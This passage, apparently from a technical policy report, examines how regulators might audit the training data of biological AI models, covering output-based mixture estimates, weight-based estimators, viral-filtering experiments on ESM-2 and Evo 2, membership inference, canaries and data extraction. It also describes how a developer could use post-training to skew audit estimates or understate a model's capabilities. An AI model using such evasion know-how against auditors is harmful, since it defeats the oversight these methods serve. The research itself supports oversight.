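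In another test, they trained GPT-2 on three mixtures of ordinary sources. The overlap was 88% when most of the data came from the web, 76% when the mix was balanced, and only 50% when books made up 70% of the data. An error that large could easily put a category with a 70% share below one half. The researchers attribute the low overlap to the similarity between books and other text, which would not be a problem for DNA. Still, a method that works on web-heavy models may not work on a model trained mostly on something else.

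### Prompts and later training

The estimates also depend on how the auditor prompts the model. Luo and colleagues compared six styles of prompt. On OLMo-1B, neutral prompts gave an overlap of 94%, while prompts asking for explanations and prompts asking for code each gave 23%. The low figure for code makes sense, because a model asked for code will write code however little of it was in its training data. But on Amber, neutral prompts gave only 79%, while conversational prompts and prompts asking for explanations each gave 92%. An auditor who didn't know the true mixture couldn't tell which style gave the most accurate estimate, though large disagreement between styles would at least show that the estimate is unreliable.

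Post-training is a bigger obstacle for commercial models. Developers train chatbots to answer questions helpfully, which changes what they write when given no specific request. Mansour and Heckel found that a chat model given a single token tends to reply with something like an offer of help. When they compared two models before and after such training, the accuracy of their dataset classifier fell from 97.4% to 89.1%. The classifier could still usually tell the two datasets apart, but that doesn't establish that the proportions of a mixture could still be estimated. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that extensive post-training may distort their estimates, and the main models in their benchmark are base models, which have had no post-training.

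Work on confidential fine-tuning data showed that a developer could also distort the estimate on purpose. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on conversations between patients and doctors. They then prompted the models with openings such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" and counted how many of the generated patients were women. This count estimated the share of women in the fine-tuning data effectively when the model had learned to write both sides of the conversation.

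A year later, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) described a defence in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*. The developer picks a false target, say 50% women, and trains the model further, rewarding outputs that bring the share of women closer to that target. The fine-tuning data stays the same, but someone who counts the outputs gets roughly the developer's chosen figure. The researchers report that the models remained useful. A developer whose data is 60% DNA could presumably use the same procedure to make its model write DNA 40% of the time. To avoid this, an auditor would need the checkpoint from before post-training, which only the developer can provide.

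### Estimates from the weights

If the weights are public, an auditor can look in them for traces of the mixture. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) does this for fine-tuned models whose base model is also available. It averages the two models' weights in different proportions to create a series of intermediate models. For each one, it calculates how training on sample records from each category would change the weights, and how closely that change points towards the fine-tuned model. The match should be closer for categories that made up much of the fine-tuning data. A small network, trained on examples with known mixtures, converts these measurements into an estimate of each category's share.

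The average error per category was 4.6 percentage points for BERT, a small language model from 2018, and 10.4 points for GPT-2. Guessing equal shares gave an error of 15.4 points. The categories were classes within a single dataset, such as news topics, and the auditor needed samples from the same source as the fine-tuning data. The approach would suit a text model fine-tuned on an unknown mix of DNA and text, but the researchers have not yet tested it on large models or on long, multi-stage training.

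Estimating the pretraining mixture from weights is at an earlier stage. In *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained many tiny models, with at most 150,000 parameters each, on mixtures of Shakespeare, children's stories and Wikipedia. They then trained another network to predict the mixture from the weights. A model's internal units can be reordered without affecting what it computes, so very different we, files can describe the same model. Their network ignores such differences. Its average error was about 12 percentage points, compared with about 20 for networks that treated the weights as a plain list of numbers. The researchers describe the task as a small-scale proxy for auditing.

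Larger collections of example models are starting to appear. In *A Night at the LLM Zoo*, Biggs and Soro (2026) trained 300 versions of GPT-2, with up to 355 million parameters, on varying mixtures of web text, books, mathematics, code and French. They found that differences between the models' weights follow differences in the mixture. They aimed to generate a new model's weights from a chosen mixture, but their collection could also help train an estimator that infers the mixture from a model. Training many copies of a large model would be too expensive, so an estimator for large models would have to learn from small ones.

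### What would have to hold for DNA and proteins

None of these experiments included biological sequences. In one respect, sequences should be easier to estimate than the categories researchers have tested, because a classifier can tell DNA from English almost perfectly and there would be few misclassifications to correct for. Distinguishing a human virus from a harmless one would be much harder, more like separating C from C++.

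The auditor would also have to include DNA in the list of categories. LLMSurgeon assigns everything to the categories it is given, as Luo and colleagues point out, so without a DNA category it would count DNA passages as code or some other kind of text. An auditor can easily add a category for a known type of data, but won't find a type they don't suspect is there.

The harder requirement is that DNA must make up the same share of the model's output as of its training data. Random one-token prompts could fail this requirement badly. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 word fragments and four DNA letters, only about one prompt in 12,500 will be a DNA letter, and the model will probably continue a word fragment with more text. The auditor could draw the tokens in proportion to their frequency in training, but that requires already knowing the share of DNA.

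It would be better to prompt the model with only the marker that separates documents. Its output should then begin with DNA as often as a training record did, but this measures DNA's share of records rather than tokens. In the worked example, counting all three passes, about 1.5% of the records are DNA if the developer stored it in stretches of 100,000 letters, and 91% if it used fragments of 150 letters. Averaging over passages, as Luo and colleagues do, would reproduce these figures instead of the 60% share of tokens. The auditor could correct this by generating every passage to its end and weighting each by its length. With the long stretches, however, only about 30 of 2,048 passages would be DNA, so the estimate would be rough, and the model would have to generate 100,000 letters at a time without drifting into something else.

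This test doesn't work on many protein models, because their developers trained them to fill in missing letters rather than to generate sequences from scratch. This hardly matters for models trained only on sequences, since their composition is seldom in doubt. The method would be most useful for models that were trained on mixed data and can generate freely, and researchers could cheaply find out whether it works on them. Training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 12 billion tokens takes about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, or roughly $12 of computing at the prices used earlier. Testing the method on a few dozen such models, with known shares of DNA and different record lengths, would show how reliable its estimates are near one half.

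## What performance on biological tasks reveals about the training data

Many protein models can't write sequences from scratch, but an auditor can still test how well they predict real ones. If a model predicts viral proteins well, that seems to suggest its developer trained it on them. This kind of test is called a behavioural probe, because the auditor infers what was in the training data from how the finished model behaves. An auditor would probably try this first, since it requires only the model and some public data.

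### Two ways to score a model

The simplest score is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about real sequences. The auditor hides one letter of a protein at a time, and the model gives each of the twenty amino acids a probability. If p is the probability of the correct letter, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

If a model gives the correct letters in a three-letter stretch probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same perplexity as choosing between four equally likely letters each time. Random guessing gives a perplexity of 20 for proteins and 4 for DNA.

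Mutation-effect prediction is closer to what biologists want from these models. In an experiment called deep mutational scanning, a laboratory makes thousands of variants of one protein, most with a single changed letter, and measures how well each variant works. The model scores the same variants:

score = ln p(new letter) − ln p(original letter)

The auditor ranks the variants by the model's score and by the laboratory's measurement, then calculates the rank correlation between the two lists. The correlation is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if the lists are unrelated. The model was not trained on data about what any variant does, so a high correlation means it has learned from ordinary sequences which changes a protein tolerates.

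### Exclusions that developers reported

The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open used these tests to check whether leaving out viral data had worked. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that Evo 2 had high perplexity on the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which they had left out of its training data. Its scores for proteins from human viruses did not correlate with the laboratory measurements. When testers tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were effectively random.

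ESM3-open allows a better comparison because its developers also trained an unfiltered version with the same amount of computing. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes et al., 2025) reports that they filtered ESM3-open's training data by removing 10.6 million sequences that resembled viral proteins or proteins from a US government list of dangerous organisms and toxins. That is about 0.4% as many as the 2.78 billion natural proteins given in the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. On 28 viral datasets, the average rank correlation was 0.28 for the unfiltered version and 0.17 for the filtered one. On 189 other datasets, it hardly differed, at 0.46 and 0.45.

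A correlation of 0.17 is weak evidence of any viral training data, because Hayes and colleagues got about the same result from BLOSUM62, a fixed table of how readily one amino acid replaces another, which contains nothing specific to the viruses tested. An auditor should therefore compare a model's score with that of a simple baseline like this one instead of with zero.

The result also depends on the test. When predicting the shapes of viral proteins, the filtered model scored 0.56 and its twin 0.60, a much smaller difference. The developers also removed 9,462 keywords, many related to viruses and toxins, from the vocabulary users can prompt the model with. An auditor who prompted the model with those words would get a poor result regardless of which sequences the model had learned from.

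### The controlled experiment

The most thorough test so far is *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions. At each of five sizes, they trained one version of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, on nearly 50 million proteins and another on the same collection without its 434,907 viral proteins, which made up only 0.88% of the records. The table shows how the filtered models differed from the unfiltered ones.

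| Parameters | Rise in perplexity on viral proteins | Change in rank correlation, 31 viral datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.6% | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 1.9% | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 7.7% | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 13% | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 19% | −0.124 |

On viral datasets, filtering changed the rank correlation by a statistically significant amount only in the two largest models. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens with model size because the unfiltered models improve faster. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On 186 non-viral datasets, filtering changed the average correlation by less than 0.009 at every size.

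This is good evidence that viral training data affects viral performance, since the twins differed in almost nothing else. But each model was trained only once, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance. The largest run used only about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 6% of the lower threshold in Executive Order 14110. If the trend continues, the effect would be clearer in models large enough to reach that threshold, but nobody has published such a comparison.

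The average drop also varies widely between virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, account for six of the 31 datasets and a little over half of the total drop, with an average of 0.342. The drop for flaviviruses, which include dengue, was 0.294, but this could be due to chance because there were only three datasets. The average drop across the nine datasets for the influenza family was only 0.018.

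An auditor who tested the 3-billion-parameter models on influenza would see almost no difference between one trained on influenza proteins and one trained on no viral proteins. This is probably because the unfiltered model had learned little about influenza. It predicted retroviruses far better than any other viral family, with a perplexity of about 2.9 compared with 5.2 for the next best.

### Why an auditor needs the twin

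An auditor normally has one model and one score, and many things besides viral training data affect that score, including the model's size. In the figures above, the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins scored about 0.07 higher on the viral datasets than the 8-million-parameter model trained with them. An auditor who took the higher score as a sign of viral data would wrongly conclude that the larger model was the one trained on viral proteins.

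A model can evidently learn something about viruses from similar proteins in other organisms, which carry no viral label. Maiwald and colleagues also trained models without the 1.9 million non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones. At 3 billion parameters, this raised perplexity on viral proteins by a further 9%. A good score therefore doesn't prove that the developer used any records labelled as viral.

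A poor score is ambiguous too. The unfiltered version of ESM3-open did much worse on viral proteins than on others. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern across the ESM models, whose perplexity on viral proteins is generally higher than on well-predicted cellular proteins but lower than on random sequences. Viral proteins are scarce in the training data and vary a great deal, so a model may score poorly on them even if its developers removed nothing.

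Training a twin would remove most of this uncertainty. A twin of the 15-billion-parameter model in the worked example would cost about $190,000 at the prices used earlier, which a regulator could afford. But the auditor would need the developer's complete data to train it, and anyone with that data can search it for viral sequences directly. Small twins would be cheaper, but the effect nearly disappears in small models. Published pairs of models could serve as a rough reference, but Maiwald and colleagues withheld theirs to prevent misuse, though a regulator might still be able to get access.

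The test is more useful for checking a specific claim. If a developer says it excluded retroviruses from the training data, but its model predicts them as well as unfiltered models of the same size and design, the auditor has good reason to ask for the data. But such claims are rare. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, only 3.2% of the models it examined have any documented safeguard, and filtering the training data is one kind among several. Developers share the training data for about 46% of the models, so the auditor doesn't need an indirect test for those.

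### Presence and share

Even with a twin model for comparison, the size of the effect is a poor guide to how much viral data the developer used. At 650 million parameters, filtering out only the virus families that infect humans removed 0.11% of the records and raised perplexity on viral proteins by 11%. Filtering out all viral proteins and their close relatives removed 4.8% and raised perplexity by 17%. The second filter removed 42 times as many records but had only about 1.6 times the effect. An auditor who assumed that the effect was proportional to the share removed would misjudge the ratio between the two shares by a factor of more than twenty.

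The test is even less suitable for deciding whether most of the data is biological. Every ESM-2 model in the experiment learned only from protein sequences, so the biological share was 100% with or without viral sequences. Conversely, a developer can lower the biological share of a mixed dataset by adding text, as described earlier, and the model would probably still predict the DNA about as well as before.

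For a rule based on hazard, such as one using Biosecurity Data Levels, presence is the more important question, and the experiment is more encouraging on that question. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families, the 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly on those families and hardly changed on the others. Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal assumes that a model needs data from a kind of virus to become good at predicting it, and this result supports that assumption. (Maiwald is a co-author of the proposal.) An auditor should therefore test each family separately, because an average over all viruses could hide the one that matters. Even then, the result concerns a whole family, whereas membership inference tests for particular records.

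Maiwald and colleagues also found that later fine-tuning can restore the lost performance at low cost, so a good score can't show how much viral data a model was trained on, or when.

### What standard evaluations miss

A low score can also mean that the auditor used a weak test. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) introduced BioRiskEval in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* and applied it to the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. Its three evaluations cover perplexity on viral genomes, mutation effects in human viruses, and the virulence of influenza strains.

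Standard scoring of mutation effects gave an average rank correlation of 0.034, in line with what the developers had reported. Wei and colleagues then used a small set of laboratory results to fit a simple formula that predicts a mutation's effect from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a sequence. When they tested the formula on other mutations, the correlation rose to between 0.15 and 0.16, comparable to that of an ESM-2 model whose developers had not filtered viruses from its training data.

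Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the model acquired relevant knowledge despite the exclusion. That may be partly right, since the model could have learned general rules about proteins from other organisms. But they also ran the test on a Llama model trained on ordinary text, and its correlation was about 0.10. A text model presumably knows very little about how viral proteins tolerate mutations, so much of the result probably comes from the laboratory data used to fit the formula.

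Standard scoring was the weaker test, but it was more useful for an auditor trying to infer the training data. It correctly suggested that Evo 2 had not learned from human viruses, while the result from the model's activations could have been mistaken for evidence that it had. However, standard scoring would lead a regulator to underestimate what someone could do with the model. Perplexity has a similar limitation, because Wei and colleagues found little connection between a model's perplexity on influenza genomes and how well its activations predicted virulence. They also stress that the correlations for mutation effects remain modest, and that their findings don't directly show that Evo 2 is a real-world threat.

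### Classifying models by capability instead

A regulator concerned about what a model can do could measure its capabilities and ignore the training data. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that evaluations should look for dangerous capabilities instead of work with listed pathogens, and should give priority to capabilities that could help cause a pandemic. Lists are easy to follow, but they go out of date and can give a false sense of security, and modern biotechnology can transfer a dangerous trait from one organism to another. The paper criticizes lists of pathogens, but much of its reasoning also applies to a rule based on a fixed share of training data.

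A majority test would cover the larger version of Evo 2, which was trained only on DNA and used about 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 20 times the lower threshold in the 2023 order. Yet the model performed poorly on standard tests involving the human viruses that worry regulators most. The test would also miss general models that are capable in biology but whose training data is mostly not biological, as described earlier. Measuring capability would avoid both errors.

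The main objection is that capability can only be measured once a model has it. Before training begins, a developer knows roughly what data it will use, so a regulator can ask for the composition while there is still time to require precautions. Tests on a partly trained model may be misleading. In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 experiment, the gap in perplexity between the filtered and unfiltered models was about 4% after 25,000 training steps and 11% after 150,000, and it was still growing when training stopped.

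A developer can also understate a model's capability more easily than the share of its training data that falls in a regulated category. To get a low score, the developer can run a standard test and stop there, as the Evo 2 results show. Under a composition rule, it would have to hide data. An auditor can look for hidden data by re-running parts of the training or by using attested hardware, but no comparable method can establish that a tester tried hard enough to find what the model can do.

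A capability rule would also need a threshold, and there is currently no good basis for choosing one. Maiwald and colleagues point out that no benchmark yet converts a change in rank correlation or perplexity into a level of biological risk for models of this kind. A majority threshold is also arbitrary, but everyone can agree on what it means once the regulator has chosen a unit.

It seems more sensible to use composition to decide which models need testing, and capability to decide what restrictions they need. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that outsiders can't easily judge what a model trained on a closed dataset might be able to do. A tester who knows which virus families are in the data knows which ones to test, and is less likely to be reassured if the model performs poorly on influenza. The 2023 order already worked partly this way, since crossing the biological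 threshold triggered a reporting duty, not a restriction.

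## Membership inference: testing whether given records were used

A performance test can suggest that a model learned from some family of viruses, but it can't identify which sequences it learned from. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a particular record, such as one measles genome, was in the training data. The auditor needs the model, a copy of the record and, for most versions of the test, the probability that the model gives to each token. Open models provide these probabilities, but many commercial services don't.

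### How the test works

Training lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a record. Most of the improvement carries over to similar records, but a little is specific to the records used in training. In the simplest test, the auditor calculates the model's loss on a record and calls the record a member of the training data if the loss is below a threshold.

Suppose an auditor runs this test on 1,000 genomes that a developer used and 1,000 that it didn't, and it flags 120 of the used genomes and 100 of the others. The true positive rate is 12% and the false positive rate 10%. A stricter threshold lowers both. To compare tests without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the chance that a random member gets a more member-like score than a random non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. A test can have a fairly good AUC and still be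 useless for accusing a developer, because an accusation requires a very low false positive rate.

The loss alone is a poor guide because it mostly depends on how predictable a record is. Any competent DNA model has a low loss on a repetitive stretch of genome, whether or not it trained on it. Some tests adjust for this by dividing the loss by the size of the record after compression, or by looking only at the tokens the model found least likely. A better adjustment uses a reference model, which is similar to the tested model but didn't train on the record:

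score = loss under the reference model − loss under the tested model

The memorisation test for training transcripts, described earlier, works this way, with an earlier checkpoint as the reference.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced membership inference in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They trained their own imitations of a target model, called shadow models, so they knew which records each had used. They then trained a second program to use the shadow models' outputs to distinguish records used in training from those that weren't, and applied it to the target. Classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services were vulnerable.

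The Likelihood Ratio Attack, one of the strongest current tests, trains many reference models on random halves of a pool of records. About half of the models have therefore used any given record. The auditor compares the tested model's loss with the losses in both groups:

ratio = probability of this loss if the record was used / probability of this loss if it was not

A ratio of 1 means that the loss reveals nothing.

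### Results on language models

Membership inference worked poorly in early tests on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using text from the Pile as members and text held out from it as non-members. The attacks barely did better than guessing. A large model typically trains on each record only once or a few times, among hundreds of billions of other tokens, so a single record leaves little trace.

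Other papers from the period reported AUCs of about 0.8, but in many of them the members were older than the non-members. One benchmark used Wikipedia text from before 2017 as members and text from after 2023 as non-members. Das and colleagues later showed that simple classifiers could beat the published attacks on several such benchmarks without using the model. The attacks may therefore have detected only differences between old and new text. An auditor of a biological model could easily make the same mistake by comparing old archive entries with ones deposited after the model's release, because laboratories sequence different organisms from one year to the next.

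Weak attacks could still have explained the earlier results. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They ran the Likelihood Ratio Attack with 128 reference models for each target. When the models were trained on a single pass through a normal amount of data, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model's AUC was only 0.553.

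Repeating the training data made the test more accurate. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.62 after one pass through a dataset and 0.74 after two passes through half of it. The test may therefore work better on biological models that are trained on the same sequences several times. However, many verdicts on individual records changed when the model was trained on the same data in a different random order.

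The cost would also be high for a model of regulated size. In the worked example, 128 reference models at about $190,000 each would cost about $24 million.

Two studies from October 2026 used better-matched records. One of them, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), tried 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. It matched members and non-members for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. A classifier that saw only the text could not tell the two groups apart. The best attacks had an average AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing, and results improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters but not beyond. Deliberately mismatching the groups shifted AUCs by up to 0.42, more than the 0.18 by which the best attacks beat guessing.

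Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran the cleanest experiment so far. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and chose one document from each pair by coin flip. They then repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, replacing some of the original data with the chosen documents. The reference was the released OLMo model, which had trained on the same data in the same order but without these documents. The table gives results for 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model and appeared once.

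| Reference | AUC | Matched pairs needed to detect a whole collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52–0.57 | Not reported |
| Published checkpoint from before this stage | 0.60 | 87 |
| Model trained on the original data in a different order | 0.75 | 14 |
| The same run without the documents | 0.77 | 13 |

No real auditor would have the last reference, and even with it the test detected only 3.8% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%. Suppose an auditor screens a million sequences, of which the developer used 2,000. At those rates the test would flag 76 sequences correctly and 9,980 wrongly, so more than 99% of the flags would be false. A score that allows for each document's own noise raised the detection rate to 8.8%, but nearly all of the flags would still be false.

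At a 1% false positive rate, repetition also raised the detection rate for scientific papers, from 6% for one copy to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight. These figures are rough because each level of repetition had only about 100 pairs. If DNA behaved like scientific papers, the worked example's three passes would give a rate between 14% and 41%.

The traces fade as training continues. Documents added in roughly the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end, but their effect was stronger to begin with, so they ended up about as detectable as later ones. Later fine-tuning into a chatbot weakened the traces much less, leaving 89% of the average effect. Membership tests may therefore work better on commercial models than estimates from generated text do.

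### The missing false positive rate

All these experiments measured the false positive rate on records that the researchers knew the model had not used. An outside auditor usually has no such records. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes membership inference unsound as proof. An accuser must show that the test would rarely give a positive result for a model that had not trained on the record. Measuring that directly would mean training many such models, but the accuser doesn't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford to repeat the training.

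For example, a model might have an unusually low loss on a measles genome because its developer trained it on that genome, because the developer trained it on a close relative, or because measles genomes are easy to predict. Comparing the loss on other genomes doesn't show which explanation is correct, since nobody can say how similar those genomes are to the measles genome in every respect that affects the loss.

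One approach is to choose at random, before training, which records to publish and which to withhold for comparison. Suppose a laboratory has 20 pairs of similar new sequences and flips a coin to decide which of each pair to publish. If a developer never used the published sequences, its model is equally likely to favour either sequence in each pair. It has about a 2% chance of favouring the published one in at least 15 of the 20 pairs, and about a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in all 20. These probabilities depend only on the coin flips, so they hold for any such model. *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2024) combines existing membership tests with a sequential hypothesis test, which evaluates evidence as it accumulates, so that an auditor can set the rate of false detections in advance.

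Canaries, which are random strings planted in a dataset, work on the same principle. Suppose the dataset's owner picks a canary at random from 1,000 strings, and a model later assigns it a higher probability than any of the other 999. If the model wasn't trained on the dataset, the chance of that result is one in 1,000. Zhang and colleagues accept canaries as sound evidence, along with watermarked data and the extraction of training data from the model.

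Canaries and coin flips only work if someone prepares them before training, so they can't be used for the public sequence archives that developers have already downloaded. They would fit the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels much better, because that scheme covers only new data. The keeper of a restricted dataset could give each approved user a copy with a different canary, and would then also know whose copy had leaked. Users would need to be told which sequences are artificial, because the canaries could otherwise spoil their research, but anyone who knows this can delete the canaries before training.

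Another response is to test a whole dataset at once. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) combines the weak signals from many records and many membership tests into one comparison with held-out records. On the Pythia models, this method correctly detected every part of the Pile. The researchers also compared held-out records with each other to check for false alarms. Banaei and colleagues similarly found that a single document was nearly undetectable, but 13 matched pairs were enough to detect a collection 80% of the time, at a 5% false positive rate.

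This result depends on the matching. The extra training data in that experiment was mostly scientific papers, and the model also got better at papers it had never seen. Its loss fell by 0.042 per token on those unseen papers, and by only a further 0.023 on papers used in training. Without unseen papers for comparison, an auditor would have attributed the whole improvement to membership. Testing more papers would not correct this error, because it affects all of them.

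### Memorisation in DNA models

There has been much less work on biological sequences. In *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four DNA models, ranging from 12.9 million parameters to 7 billion (Evo). They used four small datasets, made up of random letters, a bacterial genome, a yeast genome, and promoters (the stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene). Each dataset had 1,000 training sequences of 256 letters, plus 100 random canaries that each appeared between one and 20 times.

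Membership inference gave AUCs of 0.70 to 0.79 across all models and datasets, but canary recovery varied much more. The researchers recovered every canary from Evo on the three real datasets, even those that appeared only once. For the smallest model, recovery rose from about 10% for canaries that appeared once to between 88% and 100% for those that appeared 20 times. For DNABERT-2, which was trained to fill in missing letters, recovery stayed at roughly 12% to 15% however often a canary appeared. An auditor who relied on one kind of test could therefore miss memorisation that another would reveal.

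These AUCs are higher than most of those for language models, but the conditions were much easier. A model that trains on 1,000 short sequences at the end of its training has far less to memorise than one that trains on 900 billion letters of DNA. The test also used the losses of known members and non-members to decide how to identify members, which an auditor could not normally do. HyenaDNA's AUC of 0.73 to 0.74 was in line with the other models, but it is hard to explain as memorisation because the model predicted its training sequences worse than the unseen ones in all four datasets, and worse than guessing evenly among the four letters. The AUCs may therefore partly reflect some other difference between the training and unseen sequences.

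In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 as its developers had released it. They had the model continue fragments of DNA from plasmids and from bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Both kinds of DNA were in its training data. From a planned 2.7 million outputs, they picked 888 groups that seemed likely to contain memorised sequences. In 85 of these groups (9.6%), an output matched at least 500 letters of training data with at least 99% identity. The longest match was 5,000 letters.

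Only 22 groups, from 14 different stretches of DNA, remained after the researchers removed repetitive sequences and those that matched several training records. They then removed cases that could be explained by a near-identical sequence in the collection used for prompting. This left 11 groups when "near-identical" meant 99% identity, and four groups, from two stretches of DNA, when it meant 98%.

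Extraction can be strong evidence that a particular sequence was in the training data, because a model is very unlikely to produce thousands of matching letters by accident. Failure to extract a sequence is weak evidence that it was absent. Evo 2's training collection contains more than 8.8 trillion letters, and this large effort recovered a tiny part of it. Extraction can also fail where membership inference works. Of the 1,000 records that Hayes and colleagues' attack ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were members, but the researchers could not extract any of those 713 with meaningful probability.

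### When a non-member is almost a member

The checks on Evo 2 were necessary because related genomes can be nearly identical. Suppose a developer trained a model on one measles genome and an auditor tests another that differs in 100 of its 16,000 letters. The second genome is a non-member by the usual definition, but the training data in effect included more than 99% of it, so the model's loss on the two will be almost the same.

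This problem also occurs outside biology. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that repetition and near-copies in ordinary text make exact membership unclear. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often label close neighbours of a training record as members. They imagine an auditor who presents a positive test result in court, and a developer who discredits it by showing how often the same test is wrong about similar records. They conclude that the tests can identify a memorised group of records but can't reliably identify which record in the group the developer used.

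The problem is probably worse for sequences, because evolution produces families of near-copies. Many developers thin out these families before training, so the version an auditor finds in a public database may not be the one the developer kept. The near-copies also make good comparison records hard to find. If the auditor compares a genome with a close relative, the model may do equally well on both and the test will miss real use, but a distant relative will differ for reasons unrelated to training.

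How much this matters depends on the rule. The outcome of a copyright case can depend on which of two similar texts the developer used. Under a rule based on hazard, a developer that used a near-copy of a restricted virus genome has still used restricted data, so it may be enough to show that the training data included some member of a group of similar records. But the similar records must fall in the same category, and the non-viral proteins that helped the ESM-2 models predict viral ones would not.

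### Why adding up verdicts gives a poor share

An auditor could try to measure a share by testing many records and counting the positive verdicts. Take the test from the start of this section, with a true positive rate of 12% and a false positive rate of 10%. If the developer used a fraction s of the candidate records, the test will flag

0.12s + 0.10(1 − s)

of them. With nothing used, it still flags 10%, and with everything used it flags only 12%. The raw count is therefore nearly useless as an estimate. The auditor can correct it with the same algebra as for a classifier's mistakes:

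s = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If the test flags 11% of the records, s = (0.11 − 0.10) / (0.12 − 0.10), or one half. This estimate is right on average, but only if the two rates are exact. The table shows what happens if both are off by half a percentage point.

| Actual true positive rate | Actual false positive rate | Share used, if the test flags 11% |
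|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 9.5% | 75% |
| 12% | 10% | 50% |
| 12.5% | 10.5% | 25% |

The formula divides every error by the gap between the rates, which is only two percentage points here, so an error of half a point shifts the estimate by 25 points. With a classifier that rarely confuses DNA with text, the same error would shift it by only about half a point.

Chance errors grow in the same way. Even if both rates were known exactly, an auditor using this test would need about 2.4 million records to match the precision of 2,400 random draws from the training data. The poor performance of summed membership scores in Luo and colleagues' comparison is therefore unsurprising.

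### How much of a known dataset was used

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *How Much of My Dataset Did You Use?*, turned this correction into a usable method called Dataset Usage Cardinality Inference. It lets a dataset's owner estimate what fraction of the dataset a developer used, with a margin of error. The owner trains at least one reference model on a random half of the dataset. Because the owner knows which half, it can measure the true and false positive rates on that model and put them into the formula.

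In the main tests, the dataset in question was 500 images within a training set of 25,000. With one reference model and a simple network, the average error was at most 6.8 percentage points, whatever the true fraction. Simply counting positive results gave errors of up to 33 points. For a network that left fainter traces of its training data, the error was up to 18 points with one reference model and 7 points with 42.

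The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 on different fractions of 50 new books. The average error was about 3 percentage points when the model was trained on 60% of the text, but 17 points when it was trained on none. The method could therefore estimate that a developer had used a sixth of an owner's data when the developer had used none. A regulator looking for a small amount of hazardous data would need the method to be most accurate in this case.

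Measuring the rates on a random half also assumes that the developer chose its records at random. When Tong and colleagues simulated a developer who preferred either the most or the least informative records, the largest error rose from about 6 to 11 points. Developers of biological models often choose sequences for quality or variety, so some error of this kind seems likely.

Reference models require a lot of computing time for large targets. In *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) estimate that one reference model for a 1.5-billion-parameter image generator takes more than 1,500 chip-hours. Their method takes about 43 minutes on one chip. It uses a different kind of generator to make altered copies of the dataset's images, and treats these copies as records that the developer can't have used. The average error for the 1.5-billion-parameter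 model was about 6 points.

The researchers have tested this only on image generators, and they left out the case in which the developer used none of the data. To apply it to DNA, an auditor would need artificial sequences that resemble the real ones in every way that affects the loss. These would be difficult to generate, since small unrealistic details could reveal that they are artificial.

Even a perfect version of these methods would not measure a composition share. Suppose an auditor applies one to the public archives in the worked example and correctly finds that the developer used all 300 billion letters of DNA. The DNA is 33% of the distinct tokens if the developer also used 600 billion tokens of text, but only 3% if it used 10 trillion. The test result is the same in both cases because the test covers only the archives.

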